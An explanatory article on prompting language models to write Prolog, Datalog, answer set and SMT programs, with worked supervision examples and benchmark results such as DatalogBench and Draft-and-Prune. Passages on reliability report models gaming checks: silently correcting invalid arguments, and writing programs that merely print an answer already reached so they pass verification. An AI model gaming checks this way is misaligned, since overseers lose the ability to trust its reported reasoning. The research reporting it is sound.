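# Language models reasoning in formal logic: how they are made to write Prolog, Datalog and checkable proof steps, and how reliable the result is

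## What does it mean to reason in machine-readable logic?

Before answering a hard question, a language model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini usually writes out steps towards the answer in ordinary sentences, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A person can read the trace and judge whether each sentence follows from the ones before it, but a conventional program cannot, because English has no exact rules about what follows from what. Machine-readable logic is a notation that has such rules and gives every statement one precise meaning, so a computer can draw conclusions itself or check someone else's.

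Reasoning in prose can look correct when it is not. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, point out that a model's final conclusion can be false even when each step is individually correct. Models can also reach the right answer through an invalid argument, as Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*. Researchers have therefore tried to get models to write some or all of their reasoning in a formal language.

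Prolog and Datalog are much older than language models. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) dates the first version of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, to 1972. One of its creators, Alain Colmerauer, wanted to automate conversation between people and machines, so pairing Prolog with a chatbot is fairly close to its original purpose. Datalog, a restricted relative of Prolog, emerged in the 1980s as a language for querying databases.

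### Facts, rules and queries

Suppose that Ana supervises Ben, and Ben supervises Cai. Anyone above a person in the chain of supervision may read that person's file. May Ana read Cai's? A logic program for this question needs five lines:

```
supervises(ana,ben).
supervises(ben,cai).
above(X,Y) :- supervises(X,Y).
above(X,Z) :- supervises(X,Y), above(Y,Z).
may_read(X,Y) :- above(X,Y).
```

A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules. The two `supervises` lines are facts. `supervises` is a predicate, the name of a relation, and `ana`, `ben` and `cai` are constants, the names of particular people. Capital letters mark variables, which can stand for anyone. The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and".

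Two rules define `above`. Under the base rule, X is above Y if X supervises Y directly. Under the recursive rule, X is above Z if X supervises some Y who is above Z. Because `above` occurs on both sides of the recursive rule, the two rules cover a chain of any length. A logician would write the recursive rule as ∀x∀y∀z ((supervises(x,y) ∧ above(y,z)) → above(x,z)), where ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". The last line, the reading rule, connects the chain to the files.

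To put the question, a user types a query:

```
?- may_read(ana,cai).
```

The answer is yes. A query may also contain a variable. The answers to `?- may_read(ana,W).` are the people whose files Ana may read, Ben and Cai.

All five lines are Horn clauses. A Horn clause of this kind has exactly one conclusion, called its head, and any number of conditions, called its body. A fact is a clause with no conditions. This restricted form makes deduction simple enough to do by hand, but it also limits what can be expressed. No Horn clause can express "either Ana or Ben supervises Dan", because that sentence has two alternative conclusions, and no rule of this form can conclude that something is false.

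If someone asks whether Cai may read Ana's file, the program answers no, which means only that nothing in the program leads to a yes. The English rule did not forbid anyone from reading anything. Treating whatever one cannot derive as false is the closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption, the answer about Cai would be "unknown". Test sets differ in which assumption they use, and this changes the accuracy expected from guessing. Beiser and colleagues put chance at 50% on ProntoQA, a closed-world set of generated problems, and at about 33% on ProofWriter, where "unknown" is a third possible answer.

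### Backwards in Prolog, forwards in Datalog

Prolog starts from the query and works back towards the facts. Its method, SLD-resolution, repeatedly replaces a goal with the conditions of a rule whose head matches it. The matching is called unification, and it fills in variables along the way. Standard Prolog systems, as Körner and colleagues explain, try clauses from top to bottom and conditions from left to right, and follow each line of search to its end before trying another. For Ana and Cai the search runs as follows:

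1. The goal `may_read(ana,cai)` matches the head of the reading rule, with X as Ana and Y as Cai. The new goal is `above(ana,cai)`.
2. The base rule would need `supervises(ana,cai)`. No such fact exists, so the interpreter backs up.
3. The recursive rule needs `supervises(ana,Y)` and `above(Y,cai)`.
4. The fact `supervises(ana,ben)` satisfies the left-hand condition and makes Y Ben. The goal `above(ben,cai)` remains.
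5. The base rule reduces it to `supervises(ben,cai)`, which is a fact. No goal remains, and the answer is yes.

Datalog, in its usual form, runs the other way. Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca (1989), in *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog*, describe a procedure that applies the rules to the known facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats until nothing new appears:

| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
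| Start | `supervises(ana,ben)`, `supervises(ben,cai)` |
| 1 | `above(ana,ben)`, `above(ben,cai)` |
| 2 | `above(ana,cai)`, `may_read(ana,ben)`, `may_read(ben,cai)` |
| 3 | `may_read(ana,cai)` |
| 4 | none |

The resulting eight facts are the program's least fixed point, the smallest set that contains the original facts and to which the rules can add nothing. Answering a query then only requires looking it up in this set. The procedure also derived facts that this query didn't need, such as that Ben may read Cai's file, and on a large database this extra work adds up.

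The two directions agree in principle. Apt and van Emden, in *Contributions to the Theory of Logic Programming*, characterised the successes of SLD-resolution by least fixed points, so whatever one method can derive, the other can too. But Prolog also commits itself to a fixed order of search, and that order can break the agreement. Suppose the recursive rule were this instead:

```
above(X,Z) :- above(X,Y), supervises(Y,Z).
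```

The rewrite does not change the logic. X is above Z if X is above somebody who supervises Z, and the forward procedure derives the same eight facts. But when Prolog is asked whether Cai may read Ana's file, the goal becomes `above(cai,ana)`. The base rule fails because Cai supervises nobody. The rewritten rule first needs `above(cai,Y)`, meaning somebody Cai is above. The base rule fails again, and the rewritten rule needs `above(cai,Y1)`, which is the same goal with the variable renamed, so Prolog repeats this step forever. With the original rule, it would have looked for anyone Cai supervises, found nobody and returned no.

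This trap is called left recursion. In *Linear Tabling Strategies and Optimizations*, Zhou, Sato and Shen (2007) use a program of the same shape, with two facts linking three items in a chain, and warn that cycles in the data can cause endless search even without left recursion. In practice the machine runs out of memory. A user seeking help on the SWI-Prolog forum, under the heading *Tabling doesn't work in 8.4.0?*, had run a left-recursive program about railway connections and hit the one-gigabyte stack limit. The fault is easy to miss because the base rule supplies Ben before the endless recursion begins, so the query about Ana and Cai still returns yes. The fault appears only when a query is false or the user asks for further answers.

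Datalog cannot get stuck in this way. The example has three people and three relations with two places each, so at most 27 different facts are possible, and a procedure that only adds facts must eventually stop. Pure Datalog keeps the number of possible facts finite by banning function symbols, which Prolog allows. With a function symbol, one could write `deputy(ana)`, `deputy(deputy(ana))` and so on without limit. Prolog does have a remedy for repeated calls, called tabling. The SWI-Prolog manual chapter *tabling.doc* explains that a tabled predicate stores its answers, suspends a call that repeats an earlier one, and resumes it once answers arrive. However, a programmer or language model writing Prolog has to switch tabling on.

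### Other formal languages

First-order logic allows "or", "not" and "there is" anywhere in a sentence, so it can express much that Horn clauses cannot. Resolution, the method Prolog's inference is based on, can in principle prove anything that follows from a set of first-order premises, but it may search forever if the statement doesn't follow. Many language-model studies use Prover9, a prover for first-order logic. Answer set programming has rules that look like Prolog's but treats negation differently, so a program can have several acceptable sets of conclusions, or none.

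A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver such as Z3 looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints, which can mix logic with arithmetic. For example, it could look for a meeting time that suits four calendars. It can also test an inference. If no values satisfy both the premises and the negation of the conclusion, the conclusion follows from the premises. A proof assistant checks proofs that a person or a model supplies. In Lean, these proofs are programs that must pass a type check.

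The choice of formal language limits what a model can express. Beiser and colleagues did not test two logic programming languages on FOLIO, a partly expert-written set of problems, because FOLIO's sentences need concepts from classical logic that standard logic programming can hardly encode.

### Who does the deduction

Researchers combine language models with these languages in three arrangements, and the division of labour is different in each.

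The model may do only the translation. It reads the story about Ana, Ben and Cai and writes the five lines, and a solver (any program that does the deduction or search mechanically) answers the query. Both the translating and the resulting text are called formalisation. Beiser and colleagues give the model an instruction and one worked example of a translation, which it imitates. If the solver is sound, a wrong answer must come from the translation.

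Alternatively, the model can write out the deduction and leave only the checking to a program. Chen and colleagues ask their model for steps in a fixed format: an identifier, the premises or earlier steps on which the step depends, a rule, and a conclusion in formal notation. For Ana and Cai a model might write:

| Step | Depends on | Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | `supervises(ben,cai)` | base rule | `above(ben,cai)` |
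| s2 | `supervises(ana,ben)`, s1 | recursive rule | `above(ana,cai)` |
| s3 | s2 | reading rule | `may_read(ana,cai)` |

A checker tests each step separately to see whether its conclusion follows from what the step cites. Checking a step is a far smaller task than finding the whole proof, and Chen and colleagues keep it small by allowing fewer than five dependencies per step.

A model can also reason through a logic program itself, without an interpreter. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) gave eight models Prolog programs and asked whether a query was provable, using an interpreter only to confirm the answer key. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) cites 2023 work in which Feng and colleagues deliberately used language models as Prolog solvers to get around parsing errors in the programs. A model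 can still answer when a missing comma would stop an interpreter, but its answer lacks the interpreter's guarantee, which was the reason for using formal logic.

### Four senses of "reliable"

"Reliable" can mean any of four things when applied to a model's formal reasoning, and a text can meet one standard but fail the next.

A text is *well-formed* if the interpreter, compiler or checker accepts it without error. Prolog will reject the recursive rule if its comma is missing. Some Datalog systems also check declarations and types. But well-formed code can still give wrong answers. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports a legal reasoning experiment in which models wrote Python code for an SMT solver and had up to three rounds to repair it after error messages. None of Claude's code ended up invalid, but 25.5% of its classifications were wrong. For DeepSeek, the figures were 23.6% invalid and 54.7%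 wrong.

A proof step is *valid* if its conclusion follows from the premises it cites. If a model cites only `supervises(ana,ben)` and the base rule, and concludes `above(ana,cai)`, the step is invalid even though the notation is correct and the conclusion is true. A grader who looks only at the final answer would miss the error. A valid step can also be useless. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) has a separate category, tautological, for steps that follow from the background constraints alone. For example, if the background includes "nobody supervises themselves", then "Ana does not supervise Ana" is valid but does not advance the argument.

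A *faithful translation* means what the original text means, no more and no less. Consider a model that replaces the reading rule with this:

```
may_read(X,Z) :- supervises(X,Y), supervises(Y,Z).
```

The program runs, every deduction from it is valid, and it correctly concludes that Ana may read Cai's file. But the rule now grants access only at a distance of exactly two levels, so Ana may no longer read Ben's file. A solver can't detect this error because its input doesn't include the original English. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) warns that a high rate of accepted proofs can create an illusion of correctness for this reason.

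A translation can also make an argument look better than it is. "Ana supervises Ben, so Ana is above Cai" is invalid as written. If a model adds the missing premise `supervises(ben,cai)`, the argument becomes valid, and the checker accepts reasoning that nobody gave. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction. Error induction is the reverse, where valid reasoning is translated into a false formal statement, and semantic drift covers the remaining mismatches of meaning.

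Written reasoning is *faithful to the process* if it produced the model's answer. A model might settle on yes because Ana sounds senior, and only then write steps s1 to s3. The steps would be well-formed and valid, and the translation exact, but they would have played no part in producing the answer. Handing the problem to a solver helps, since the reported answer then comes from running the program, but the program can simply contain an answer the model has already reached. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, studied models that write a trace before the program, and found that some programs merely print an answer from the trace. In the example here, such a program would consist of the single fact `may_read(ana,cai)`. Checking the output cannot catch this when the answer is right, and all 26 programs of this sort with a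 correct answer passed.

### Scores and rewards

Two measures recur in this research, execution rate and execution accuracy. Beiser and colleagues define the execution rate as the share of all problems for which the model writes syntactically correct formal text that the solver can run. Execution accuracy is the share of those runnable texts that lead to the right answer. Overall accuracy is the product of the two.

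Suppose a model translates 100 yes-or-no problems, 80 of its programs run, and 60 of those give the right answer. Its execution rate is 80%, its execution accuracy is 60/80, or 75%, and its overall accuracy is 60%. If another model gets only 40 programs to run but 38 of them are right, its execution accuracy is 95%, though its overall accuracy is only 38%. Real execution rates vary even more. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) tested 13 models using the translation method of Logic-LM, an earlier system that pairs a model with solvers, and found execution rates from 1% to 94%. NL2LOGIC's own method, which builds each formula piece by piece and validates the pieces, reached 99%.

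Some systems guess or reason in prose when a program fails to run, which makes overall accuracy even harder to interpret. In the example, random guesses on the 20 failures would be right about ten times, raising overall accuracy from 60% to 70% without improving the logic.

Neither number reliably detects an unfaithful translation, because a program needs only one right answer to score. The two-level rule above, for example, would count as a success on the question about Ana and Cai. A stricter test compares everything a program derives with everything it should derive. *DATALOGBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Datalog on inputs the model has not seen, and counts a task as solved only if the output matches exactly on all of them. The two-level rule would fail this test because it derives only one permission, while the correct program derives three.

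Developers can also use automatic checks to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a question and a program scores each one, typically 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. As *ReSyn* (2026) describes, training then makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

A reward based only on the final answer would give full credit to the invalid step from `supervises(ana,ben)` to `above(ana,cai)`. Chen and colleagues therefore give 1.0 only when the answer is right and the prover has verified every step. A right answer with an unverified step gets 0.3, a wrong answer in the correct format gets 0.1, and anything else gets 0.

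## Can prompting alone make a model write its reasoning as a logic program?

Capable models write logic programs on request, with no extra training. In *PrologMCP*, Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 a page of instructions and 400 short reasoning problems to translate into Prolog. Every program loaded on the first attempt, and every answer was right. But those problems were written in plain, uniform sentences. With weaker models or messier text, many programs fail to run or give wrong answers. Most systems therefore run each program and prompt the model for another if it fails.

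### The translate, run, repair loop

PrologMCP connects a model to a Prolog interpreter through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and outside tools. For the earlier question of whether Ana may read Cai's file, its loop would go as follows:

1. The model receives the story, the question and instructions for writing Prolog. The instructions tell it to translate mechanically, sentence by sentence, without working out the answer. They include small examples such as `nice(X) :- kind(X).`
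2. The model writes the five-line program and the query `may_read(ana,cai)`, each between fixed tags. A parser cuts them out of the surrounding text and treats a missing tag as an error.
3. The server loads the program into a fresh Prolog session and runs the query. If the query succeeds the answer is "true", and if it fails the answer is "false".
4. If the program doesn't load or the query crashes, the system sends the error message back to the model, with a line number where possible.
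5. The model writes another version. After five failed attempts the system gives up, and the question counts as wrong.

Other systems differ mainly in the prompt, which often contains one or more complete worked translations.

The loop can repair only errors that the interpreter detects. If the model writes `supervise` in a rule where the facts say `supervises`, Prolog reports that no such relation exists. But a program with `supervises(ben,ana)` in place of `supervises(ana,ben)` loads without an error, and the system wrongly answers that Ana may not read the file. PrologMCP includes tools for investigating such cases, including one that returns the tree of steps behind a result. However, every program in the experiment loaded on the first try, so the experiment used only the tools for loading and querying and doesn't show how well models repair their programs.

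Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, did vary the amount of repair. They used AR-LSAT, a set of 230 multiple-choice logic questions from the American law school admission test, and had GPT-4o write one program per question:

| Repair rounds allowed | Programs that ran | Of those, right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 41.1% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
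| 2 | 97.4% | 46.9% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 37.3% | 36.5% |

Repair got nearly every program to run, but more than half of the running programs still gave the wrong answer. Ni and colleagues conclude that extra rounds of repair can make a program executable without making it correct. The drop in the last row is probably mostly variation between runs. Only about six programs were still failing to run after two rounds, so a third round could not account for a drop of 21 correct answers.

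### From Logic-LM to sampling until a program runs

The loop goes back to Logic-LM, which Liangming Pan and colleagues published in 2023. *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025) describes its three modules: a model translates the problem, one of four solvers computes a result, and a simple program turns the result into an answer. An optional component returns syntax errors to the model. LINC, by Theo Olausson and colleagues, followed in the same year. It translates each problem into first-order logic several times and takes a majority vote over the solver's results.

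Language models of that period were poor at deduction in prose, so using a solver helped a lot. Ishay, Yang and Lee (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Answer Set Programs*, tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on logic puzzles, such as matching three carpenters to prices and types of wood. They split the translation from puzzle to logic program into stages. The model listed the objects, named a relation between them, wrote rules that allow every possible matching, and turned each clue into a constraint that rules some matchings out. GPT-4 solved 92 of 100 test puzzles this way, compared with 21 when it answered directly.

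Syntax was already a minor problem with GPT-3. Of the 21 mistakes Ishay and colleagues counted, three were syntax errors and 13 were constraints that ran but had the wrong meaning. One such constraint made a house 15 square feet larger than another when it should have been 15 square feet smaller. GPT-4 made eight mistakes, none of them in syntax.

Logic-LM did worse on harder text. On AR-LSAT, according to figures that Ni and colleagues compiled, only 32.6% of its GPT-4 programs ran, and its accuracy was 19.6%. Accuracy rose to 43.0% when the system answered in prose wherever the program failed, so more than half of the correct answers came from prose. GPT-4 scored 35.1% when it reasoned in prose on every question.

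In *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language*, Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi (2024) discarded any Prolog program that didn't run, raised the temperature slightly (the setting that controls how random the model's output is) and asked the model again. They accepted the answer of the first program that ran. Most failures came from how models handled variables. A Prolog variable cannot change its value once it has one, so a line like "total = total + 5", which is normal in Python, doesn't work.

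GPT-4 got one of their puzzles wrong when it reasoned in prose, but its Prolog program produced the right answer. The puzzle asks for a four-digit number whose digits decrease from left to right and add up to 20. The last digit is odd, the middle two differ by more than 3, and one digit is four times another. In prose, GPT-4 worked through the cases and answered 9731, falsely claiming that 3 is four times 1. When writing Prolog, it only had to state the constraints, using comments to work out unstated ones, such as that the first digit can't be zero. Prolog then searched for the number and found 9821.

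GPT-4 and two older models all scored above 98% on Navigate, a set of generated problems about following directions, when they wrote their reasoning in Prolog. GPT-4 also scored higher with Prolog than with prose on GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems. That comparison is less reliable because the prose scores came from other researchers' reports, GPT-4 had already trained on GSM8K's training questions, and the eight worked examples in the Prolog prompt came from GSM8K's test questions.

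Sampling until a program runs raises the execution rate, but it does not select for correct programs. If *r* is the execution rate of a single attempt, *q* is the execution accuracy and the attempts are independent, allowing *n* of them gives an overall accuracy of

(1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ) × *q*

With *r* at 60% and *q* at 75%, one attempt gives 45% accuracy and five give about 74%. More attempts cannot raise accuracy above 75%, because the search stops at the first program that runs, even if it is wrong. The ceiling may be lower in practice, since problems that need many attempts are likely to also be hard to translate correctly. The method therefore suits tasks where most errors are syntax errors, and it helps little on AR-LSAT, where most programs that run are wrong.

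### Choosing the language and wording the prompt

The wording of the example in the prompt can matter as much as the loop. Beiser and Penz had GPT-4o-mini translate ProntoQA problems into answer set programs, with a single attempt and no repair. The prompt always contained one worked translation, which they wrote in four ways:

| Worked example in the prompt | Programs that ran | Of those, right | Overall accuracy |
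|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless relation names (`p1`, `p2`) | 86.0% | 49.3% | 42.4% |
| Real names | 90.4% | 77.9% | 70.4% |
| Real names, in a code block | 91.8% | 88.5% | 81.2% |
| The same, with explanatory comments | 97.0% | 98.6% | 95.6% |

Very little of this improvement came from better syntax. Even with meaningless names, 86% of the programs ran, but their answers to these true-or-false questions were no more accurate than chance. A solver works the same way whether a relation is called `supervises` or `p1`, but meaningful names help the model keep track of what each symbol stands for as it writes. The comments put information from the original problem next to the code, which probably makes this easier still.

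The effect was weaker elsewhere. On ProofWriter, the same changes raised accuracy with answer set programming from 49.2% to 69.8%. With Pyke, a rule language for Python that resembles Prolog, comments slightly lowered accuracy on ProntoQA, from 93.8% to 91.0%. Beiser and Penz also report beating prose on ProofWriter by about 50 points, but their prose baseline scored 19%, well below the 33% expected from guessing, so the gap is weak evidence about prose reasoning in general.

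Beiser and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison, with seven models, eight prompt styles and about 306,000 queries. They compared Pyke, answer set programming and two notations for first-order logic. One notation uses the logician's symbols, such as ∀ and →. The other is the plain-text format of NLTK, a Python library. Both end up in Prover9, so the solver is the same. Averaged over ProntoQA and ProofWriter, overall accuracy was:

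| Language | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First-order logic, symbols | 65.3% |
| First-order logic, NLTK format | 60.4% |
| Answer set programming | 53.9% |
| Pyke | 45.8% |

On average, first-order logic scores far higher than Pyke, while the gap between the two notations is small compared with its margin of error. Results also differ widely between models. Llama-8B, a small open model, scored only 6.8% with answer set programs but 54.9% in the NLTK format. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best with answer set programs, at 88.8%, but this fell to 48.2% when its output was limited to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) instead of 20,480.

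A developer can get Prolog without asking the model to write it. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, had models write first-order logic and used a conventional program to convert it into the solver's syntax, including Horn clauses for Prolog. The conversion to Prolog only works if the problem can be expressed as Horn clauses.

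### Discarding programs that cannot be right

Draft-and-Prune addresses the weakness of sampling until a program runs. It uses the solver's result, as well as the fact that the program ran, to decide whether to trust a translation. For each question it repeats the following process up to 20 times:

1. The model drafts a plan in English that lists the objects, the variables and how each sentence should become a constraint. A high temperature makes the plans differ.
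2. At temperature zero, the model turns the plan into a program, with up to two rounds of repair.
3. The solver tests every answer option against the program.
4. If exactly one option passes, the program gets a vote. If none passes, or more than one, the system discards the program.

Suppose a question asks which of five people could speak third at a meeting, and exactly one option is right. If the model's program allows nobody to speak third, it probably contains an extra constraint, and if it allows three people to, it is probably missing one. Software can detect both errors without human help by checking whether the program allows exactly one option.

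On AR-LSAT, discarding these programs raised GPT-4's accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4% with 20 programs per question. The best earlier system in the comparison scored 53.3%. When Ni and colleagues imitated LINC's majority vote with GPT-4o, without pruning, accuracy rose only from 38% with one program to 45% with 20, while Draft-and-Prune reached 78%. Pruning made almost no difference on three easier test sets, where GPT-4's programs were already at least 98% accurate.

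With GPT-4o, the method uses about 125,000 tokens per question, compared with about 40,000 for sampling 20 prose answers and taking a vote, though the vote scored only 38%. A program that misrepresents the text can still pass the test if it leaves exactly one option standing. The test also depends on the question's format, because an open question such as "whose files may Ana read?" has no expected number of answers to check against. Of GPT-4's 51 remaining failures, the system had discarded every program in 19, none of the surviving programs was right in 16, and a correct program was outvoted in the other 16.

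### When does writing logic beat prose?

For short, clearly worded problems, a current reasoning model gains almost nothing from writing logic. Writing logic helps when the deduction is long or cluttered, or when the problem uses a rule in an unusual sense. It works less well than prose when the text is hard to translate into logic or the model is bad at following the format.

| Problems | Model | Prose | Logic | Source |
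|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, five steps | GPT-5 | 98.6% | 98.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| LogicalDeduction, ordering puzzles | Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.7% | 98.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| AR-LSAT | Kimi-K2.5 | 95.7% | 95.4% | Ni and colleagues |
| AR-LSAT | DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 93.8% | Ni and colleagues |
| PARARULE-Plus, general sample | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | Mensfelt and colleagues |
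| PARARULE-Plus, unusual negation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 100% | Mensfelt and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues ran the most controlled of these comparisons. Each model got one attempt in each mode, with no repair and no voting, and if a program failed to run, its answer was replaced with a random guess. Across three test sets, the solver changed average accuracy by between −0.25 and +0.63 percentage points for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model. All four did slightly worse with it on the ordering puzzles. In 2023, Logic-LM improved GPT-4's accuracy by more than 11 points on two of the same test sets. Prose reasoning has improved so much since then that the two methods now score about the same on these tests.

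Scores on AR-LSAT are now close to their limit too. Ni and colleagues found eight wrong labels and one question that didn't match its text, so even a flawless reasoner would score only about 96%, roughly what Kimi-K2.5 already scores when reasoning in prose. The comparison behind DeepSeek-R1's gain was uneven, because Draft-and-Prune could choose among ten programs per question while the prose method had one attempt. But when Ni and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with voting over an equal number of prose answers, the logic programs still scored higher.

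#### Long and cluttered problems

To get past the ceiling, Wang and colleagues generated problems that need up to 17 steps of deduction. Reasoning in prose and writing logic for a solver were nearly equal in accuracy up to five steps. Logic then led by 5 points at six to nine steps, by 8 at ten to 13, and by 14 at 14 to 17. Adding irrelevant facts and rules also hurt prose more, lowering its accuracy from 83.0% to 77.0%, while logic fell from 86.7% to 83.7%.

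Accuracy also fell as proofs got longer when the model wrote logic programs. The solver makes no more mistakes on long proofs than on short ones, but the translation gets harder because the model has to define more relations and name them consistently. When the model reasoned in prose, it typically went wrong by making a bad inference or misreading a premise.

These generated problems suit formal logic in one respect, since their rules all fit the Horn form. But the researchers discarded any problem where a language model's answer to the English text differed from the solver's. That should favour reasoning in prose, yet the solver still did better. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2025, so the point at which the solver takes the lead has probably moved since.

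#### Rules with an unusual meaning

Mensfelt and colleagues found a different advantage. In PARARULE-Plus, the word "not" inside a rule refers only to the facts stated at the start. For example, a story might include the rule "if someone is not dull then they are kind" and never state that Charlie is dull, although other rules imply it. Charlie still counts as not dull under this convention, and is therefore kind. The prompts explained the convention, but on one such problem OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini inferred that Charlie was dull and answered wrongly.

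The researchers then selected 200 problems in which the convention changes the answer or an ordinary Prolog program would loop forever. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its reasoning mode scored 95% and o4-mini scored 94% when reasoning in prose. When writing Prolog, Claude scored 100% and GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, scored 99%. A program states the convention once and the interpreter applies it every time, but a model reasoning in prose can revert to the usual meaning at any step.

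However, the Prolog prompt also spelled out how to encode the convention. The model had to copy each stated fact into a relation called `initially` and make every "not" in a rule check only that copy, so the researchers had already solved the hardest part of the translation. The correct answer to all 200 questions was "false", so the set can't reveal cases where the model wrongly answers "false" instead of "true".

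Whether Prolog saves time or tokens depends on the model. On the general sample, GPT-4.1 scored 100% with Prolog and 76.2% when answering directly. With Prolog, it was also practically as accurate as o4-mini and took less than half as long, 4.2 seconds against 11.3. Claude already scored 98.8% when asked for a one-word answer. It scored 100% in both its Prolog and reasoning modes, but the Prolog mode used about 50% more tokens.

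#### Text that resists translation

*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers in text with programs for the SMT solver Z3, using o3-mini, two DeepSeek models and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The effect of the solver ranged from a gain of 34.8% on ProofWriter to a loss of 44.5% on FOLIO. Most of the models also did better with text on ProntoQA. On StrategyQA, whose questions depend on everyday facts rather than stated rules, o3-mini did slightly better with the solver and the other models did worse.

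The contrast between ProofWriter and FOLIO fits how the two datasets were made. ProofWriter's sentences come from a generator, so each one has an obvious formal counterpart. People wrote much of FOLIO, so a translator has to decide how to represent ordinary phrasing and how to handle unstated assumptions. Readers can often tolerate a vague step in prose that would make a formal proof fail.

Small reasoning models can do badly at translating problems into logic because they keep solving them in prose, despite instructions to write logic. Wang and colleagues found that, for this reason, the DeepSeek-R1 versions with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters produced almost no programs that ran. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 exceeded 90% execution accuracy on two of the three test sets. Models of 14 to 32 billion parameters from two families came close to GPT-5.

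A user who can't tell in advance which kind of problem they have can sample several programs and see how much they differ. Ganguly and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty about each token, the usual signal, failed to identify wrong programs. Variation in the structure of the sampled programs worked much better on logical tasks. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty score more than 93% of the time. By combining such signals and declining to answer the most doubtful questions, they cut the error rate by 14% to 100%, depending on the task.

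## How often are the programs correct?

Most of the results so far count right answers to single questions. DatalogBench, by Li and colleagues, is a stricter test that checks whole programs. Six models wrote a correct program about 53% of the time when given only the question and the names and types of the relations. Two coding agents, which could run and revise their programs, reached 83.1% and 86.8%.

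### What DatalogBench tests

Li and colleagues adapted the benchmark's 136 tasks from public collections of logic programs. The tasks range from tracing which functions in a piece of software can call each other to finding routes through a network. To stop models from succeeding by reciting a published program, the researchers renamed the relations, generated new data and wrote every question by hand. The reference solutions have a median of three rules, and the longest has 57.

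If the supervision example were one of these tasks, the model would receive the access rule in English, the input relation `supervises` and the output relation `may_read`. It would have to write rules that work for any organisation, not just for Ana, Ben and Cai. It would also have to invent `above`, which is an auxiliary predicate, a relation that the program needs but the prompt doesn't name.

Each task has one demonstration dataset, which may appear in the prompt, and one to seven held-out datasets. A program is correct only if it gets every held-out dataset exactly right.

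A few datasets might fail to expose a wrong program, so Li and colleagues tested the grader too. They damaged the reference programs by deleting a rule, deleting a condition or swapping a variable. Of the 1,521 damaged programs that still compiled, the held-out data exposed 94.7%. But the researchers had chosen the data partly for its ability to catch these kinds of damage, and the share fell to 86.6% when they tried five other kinds. Small changes to comparisons, such as "less than" becoming "at most", were the hardest to catch, with only 77 of 124 exposed. Some of the undetected changes may not have affected what the program computes, so these rates are lower bounds.

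The task descriptions may be less reliable than the grader. Three reviewers read 24 of them without seeing the solutions, and for 11 of the 24, at least one reviewer judged the description too vague to determine a single answer. Some programs that the benchmark marks as wrong may therefore follow from a reasonable reading of the description.

### What Soufflé checks before running a program

Datalog has no standard syntax. DatalogBench uses the dialect of Soufflé, a Datalog system that translates programs into C++ and is popular for analysing software. In this dialect, the supervision program looks like this:

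```
.decl supervises(x:symbol, y:symbol)
.decl above(x:symbol, y:symbol)
.decl may_read(x:symbol, y:symbol)
above(X,Y) :- supervises(X,Y).
above(X,Z) :- supervises(X,Y), above(Y,Z).
may_read(X,Y) :- above(X,Y).
```

The last three lines are the same as in Prolog. The first three are declarations, which, as Soufflé's *Relations* page explains, every relation must have. They name each column and give its type, here `symbol`, which means text. Soufflé's documentation of rules describes further checks:

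- Soufflé works out the type of each variable from where it appears, and the types must be compatible. A rule cannot match a column of names with a column of numbers.
- Every variable must be grounded, meaning that it appears directly in at least one condition without "not". The rule `top(X) :- !supervises(Y,X).`, where `!` means "not", is an attempt to say that someone with no supervisor is at the top. Soufflé rejects it because nothing in the rule determines which people to consider.
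- Negation must not be circular. A program cannot define a junior as anyone who isn't senior and a senior as anyone who isn't junior.

One violation is enough for Soufflé to reject the whole program, even if every other line is right.

### How the models did

The table shows results averaged over three runs, with no example in the prompt. For the last column, Li and colleagues used a conventional program to add missing declarations of auxiliary predicates, without changing any rules.

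| Model | Compiled | Correct | Correct with declarations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.5% | 65.7% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.5% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 74.3% | 53.2% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.5% | 45.6% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking | 60.0% | 45.3% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, not thinking | 67.9% | 43.4% | 43.4% |

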